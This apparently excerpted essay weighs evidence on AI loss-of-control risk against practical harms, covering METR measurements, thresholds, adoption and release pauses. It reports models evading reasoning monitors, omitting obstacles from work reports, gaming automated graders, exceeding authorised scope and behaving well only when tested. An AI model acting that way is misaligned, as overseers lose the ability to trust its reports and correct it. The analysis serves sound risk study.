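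One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics mostly wanted to see real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or new lethal technologies, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both groups.

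The small effect is partly due to arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent, because that alone would make the present estimate higher than 0.1 per cent. So the result doesn't show that the sceptics were stubborn. A surprising event could still move them a long way, and the Hugging Face attack of 2026 was at least similar to what they had asked to see. Asking the same 22 people again would be cheap and informative.

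Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. They said so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it builds its own successors. The statement gives no equally clear condition under which the other side would be wrong, though it does give that side's median dates for strong AGI, which ranged from 2030 to 2035.

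Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and Kokotajlo on the other both thought AI might reach top human scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. So neither result would be much evidence for one side over the other. A useful indicator must be one on which they expect different results, and they said they were working together to find some.

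### How far one piece of evidence moves two readers

Even when people agree on what a piece of evidence means, it may not bring them together. Take two readers and some invented numbers. The first gives a 1 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI, and the second gives 20 per cent. Both see a piece of evidence that they agree is four times as likely if loss of control is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, is simplest to apply to odds:

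new odds = old odds × 4

| Invented example | First reader | Second reader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 1% (odds of 1 to 99) | 20% (1 to 4) | 19 points |
| After one piece | 3.9% (4 to 99) | 50% (4 to 4) | 46 points |
| After two pieces | 13.9% (16 to 99) | 80% (16 to 4) | 66 points |
| After four pieces | 72.1% (256 to 99) | 98.5% (256 to 4) | 26 points |

Both readers reason correctly, but the first piece of evidence more than doubles the percentage-point gap between their estimates. The second reader's odds stay about 25 times the first reader's. The first reader concludes that loss of control is more likely than not only after the fourth piece.

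Reassuring evidence would bring the two readers' estimates together sooner. If they saw something four times as likely when loss of control isn't coming as when it is, the first reader's estimate would fall to about 0.25 per cent and the second's to about 5.9 per cent, less than six percentage points apart.

Real disputes are harder because people disagree about the factor of four. Jacob Coxon thinks the Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence of danger than the Breakthrough Journal writers do. Their factor is much closer to one, and a factor of exactly one would leave everyone's estimate unchanged. The calculation also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent. Four break-outs with the same cause, such as one company's faulty training method, should count for much less than four unrelated ones.

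### Six indicators

The table lists the readings that would support each side, and the rest of this section covers those readings as of November 2026.

| Indicator | Would favour the practical view | Would favour the loss-of-control view |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI completes | Growth stalls, or gains on tests don't carry over to real work | Length keeps doubling in real work, including work that needs judgement |
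| AI's share of AI research | The speed-up levels off and people still supply the main ideas | The speed-up compounds and AI supplies the main ideas |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Models cross them and safeguards hold | Models cross them faster than safeguards improve |
| Help to novices in biology | Trials find little effect | A large effect would raise catastrophic risk, but through human misuse |
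| Pace of adoption | Slow, with people able to take tasks back | Fast, and in systems that society can't do without |
| Pauses and cancelled releases | Companies stop until they have fixed the problem | Companies resume with the problem unsolved because rivals are catching up |

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, guessed that the best models would reach 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

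*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But the models did worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

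AI agents seem less capable at real work inside AI companies than the tests suggest. OpenAI's own figures, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show that its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. So in this work, the task length at which they succeed half the time is a few hours at most, far short of a week. They succeed 79 per cent of the time when monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

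Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that the well-known forecasts overestimate real ability by a growing margin. He is probably right that they overestimate it now. It is harder to establish that the margin is growing, because OpenAI warns that its staff may change the tasks they give the agents as the models improve, and harder tasks would hold down the success rate. The agents' success rates have also risen quickly, from 23 and 13 per cent in March. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. The tests therefore favour those who expect rapid change, while the record from real work gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support.

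### AI's share of AI research

The most important new measurement is of how much AI speeds up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. The main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the reason. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls this figure very uncertain.

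People still run AI research, mostly using AI as an assistant. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait days for an experiment to finish. OpenAI researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind the latest models, although one said an agent had suggested important ones.

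METR's result surprised even some people who worry about AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

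Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the speed-up plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra, speaking for herself, thinks it already has. On METR's central figures, AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, so AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is below the threshold if only AI's contribution counts, but the uncertainty easily includes a doubling.

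Whether the speed-up compounds matters more than whether it has reached a factor of two. If faster research produces models that speed up research further, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If experiments, data or human judgement limit the process, progress could settle at a higher but steady rate, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident and changed its mind several times during the assessment.

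Faster research can also reduce the chance to correct mistakes. Suppose a safety team needs a year to understand why a model deceived its users. If the company's models are improving at twice the old rate, they will make two years' worth of progress in that time, and the team's conclusions will apply to models further behind the ones in use.

Outsiders can hardly check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the joint statement of 2025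 warned that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and possibly catastrophic. Part of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic hasn't released, so the public would have known less about it if the company hadn't invited METR in.

### Thresholds and help to novices

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and rated it "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biology and chemistry in its system card, a safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reaches "High" for AI self-improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds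 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These declarations show that capability is rising, but they are poor evidence about whether people will stay in control. The companies wrote the thresholds and mostly judge for themselves when a model has crossed one. A declaration can also be a good sign, because a company that wanted to hide a danger wouldn't make one. Safeguards are a better indicator, and the evidence on them is mixed. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, but it also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

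The best test for biology is to give beginners laboratory tasks and see whether AI helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which appeared in early 2026, seems to be the only randomised trial of this kind so far. It gave 153 novices a set of tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI finished the core steps, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, but the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

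That is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025. But the percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with the models of 2026, and OpenAI's "High" rating for biology can't replace one because it rests largely on tests of the model itself. A large effect in a new trial would justify more worry about catastrophe, but it would mainly support those who think the danger comes from people who use AI, because the model would have done what the novice asked.

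### Adoption and pauses

Revenue is a rough guide to adoption. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in the first months of 2026. These figures don't necessarily show that adoption is accelerating, because combined growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, a quarter of its size, grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second because the faster company makes up more of the total. Todd describes this pattern, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

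AI companies are adopting AI very quickly. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day, up from $1,500 in September. That counts against the idea that organisations always adopt new technology slowly, although an AI company has unusually cheap access to agents and staff who know how to use them. Most of the economy still fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption better.

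The joint statement opposes giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. A public count of the critical systems that AI can operate without human approval would be a better indicator than revenue or spending, which don't show what organisations allow AI to do on its own. A hospital that pays for a million chatbot answers a day has adopted AI more widely than one that lets a single agent change patients' doses, but the second has taken the greater risk. The count could also include whether people could still run each system by hand.

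Pauses in AI releases are evidence about the disagreement between Joseph Carlsmith and the superforecasters, which was mostly about how well people would respond to dangerous AI. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A company that holds back a valuable product for this reason shows that it can respond to a warning, which is a reason to lower Carlsmith's estimate that people will fail to stop power-seeking systems. It also confirms that its training produced a model with the fault, which is a reason to raise his estimate that systems will seek power in unintended ways.

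What happens afterwards is more informative. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes a brilliant model that often misunderstands what users want and is good at producing whatever an automated grader will score highly. That is one blogger's judgement, though he also reports that most users' feedback was negative. His account doesn't show that OpenAI failed to fix the fault that stopped GPT-6.1.

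The wider industry has done less than it has promised. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR's assessment, which covered the same weeks, gives no sign that Anthropic's own progress had slowed by October. For now, companies seem willing to delay a product when they find a specific fault, but they have yet to show that they will slow down together.

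### What would make practical harms weigh more

Rising damage would be the most direct reason to give practical harms more weight. The FBI's next report will allow the first comparison with its 2025 figures on AI-related crime. However, a rise in the AI-related share would be strong evidence only if total losses also rose faster than before. Officials would have to start recording whether AI played a part in suicides, homicides and wars before a rise in those harms could be detected.

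Practical harms could also carry more weight in the comparison without getting worse, if losing control of AI became less likely. That would happen if several generations of more capable agents worked on real computer systems for years and outside investigators looked hard for break-outs but found none that mattered. It would also happen if the length of tasks AI can complete stopped growing. In both cases, the tools behind practical harms would remain available, including the apps schoolboys use to fake nudes and the chatbots gangs use.

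If we assume for simplicity that losing control would kill everyone within ten years, the break-even probability against the world's murders is again about 0.055 per cent. The invented reader who starts at 1 per cent would need three independent pieces of reassuring evidence, each as strong as the one above, to fall below that point. The reader who starts at 20 per cent would need five. A single quiet year is probably weaker evidence than that, since both readers may have expected one.

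### What would raise both together

Mass unemployment caused by AI would be a huge practical harm, and on two of the views it would also make a catastrophe more likely. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments that no longer needed most people's work or taxes might become less responsive to them. And AI that could do nearly every job as well as people, and more cheaply, would be close to the strong AGI that Narayanan and Kapoor say would defeat their view. A recession could put just as many people out of work without being evidence about AI.

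On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) contrasts the statement's urgency with the confidence of the researchers who founded the field in 1956. So many signatures show that concern has spread well beyond the AI companies, but readers can't tell from them which danger worried each signatory most.

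Concentrated power would increase both practical harms and long-term risks. If one company had much better AI than anyone else, it could charge high prices, put competitors out of business and influence what people read. It would also be better placed to help someone seize power, and outsiders would be less able to notice or stop an AI system that had escaped the company's control. The gap between a company's best internal model and the best public one is therefore worth tracking. Everyone else has time to prepare if the gap is a few weeks, but at the pace METR found, a company with a year's lead could make a great deal of progress that outsiders don't see.

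Democratic governments could reduce both dangers by requiring companies to report their internal models. But if a government used that information to take control of the strongest models, it might only move the concentrated power from a company to the state.

### What no indicator may show in advance

A system that behaves well only while people are testing it would get the same good test results as a safe one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe system passes a test 95 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one that usually recognises the test passes 90 per cent of the time. Someone who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the system was deceptive should lower that estimate only to about 19 per cent after it passes. Running the same test a hundred times wouldn't help much, because a system that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

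OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Even a fall in those signs would be ambiguous, because a later model might be less aware of tests or better at hiding its awareness. For the same reason, a long period without incidents is less reassuring if the systems can choose when to cause one.

Developers can make deception harder by testing systems on tasks that look exactly like ordinary work, monitoring them after release and studying their internal workings. These methods would probably catch a system that misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is watching. They would have more trouble with one that behaves well everywhere until it has enough power to succeed, because until then only its internal workings could reveal the deception. A secret loyalty that a company executive had trained into a military system could stay hidden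 in the same way.

Narayanan, Kapoor and "AI 2027" agree on how to act in the meantime. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, so they advise against giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. An electricity company that followed this advice would keep its engineers even after an AI system had passed every test.
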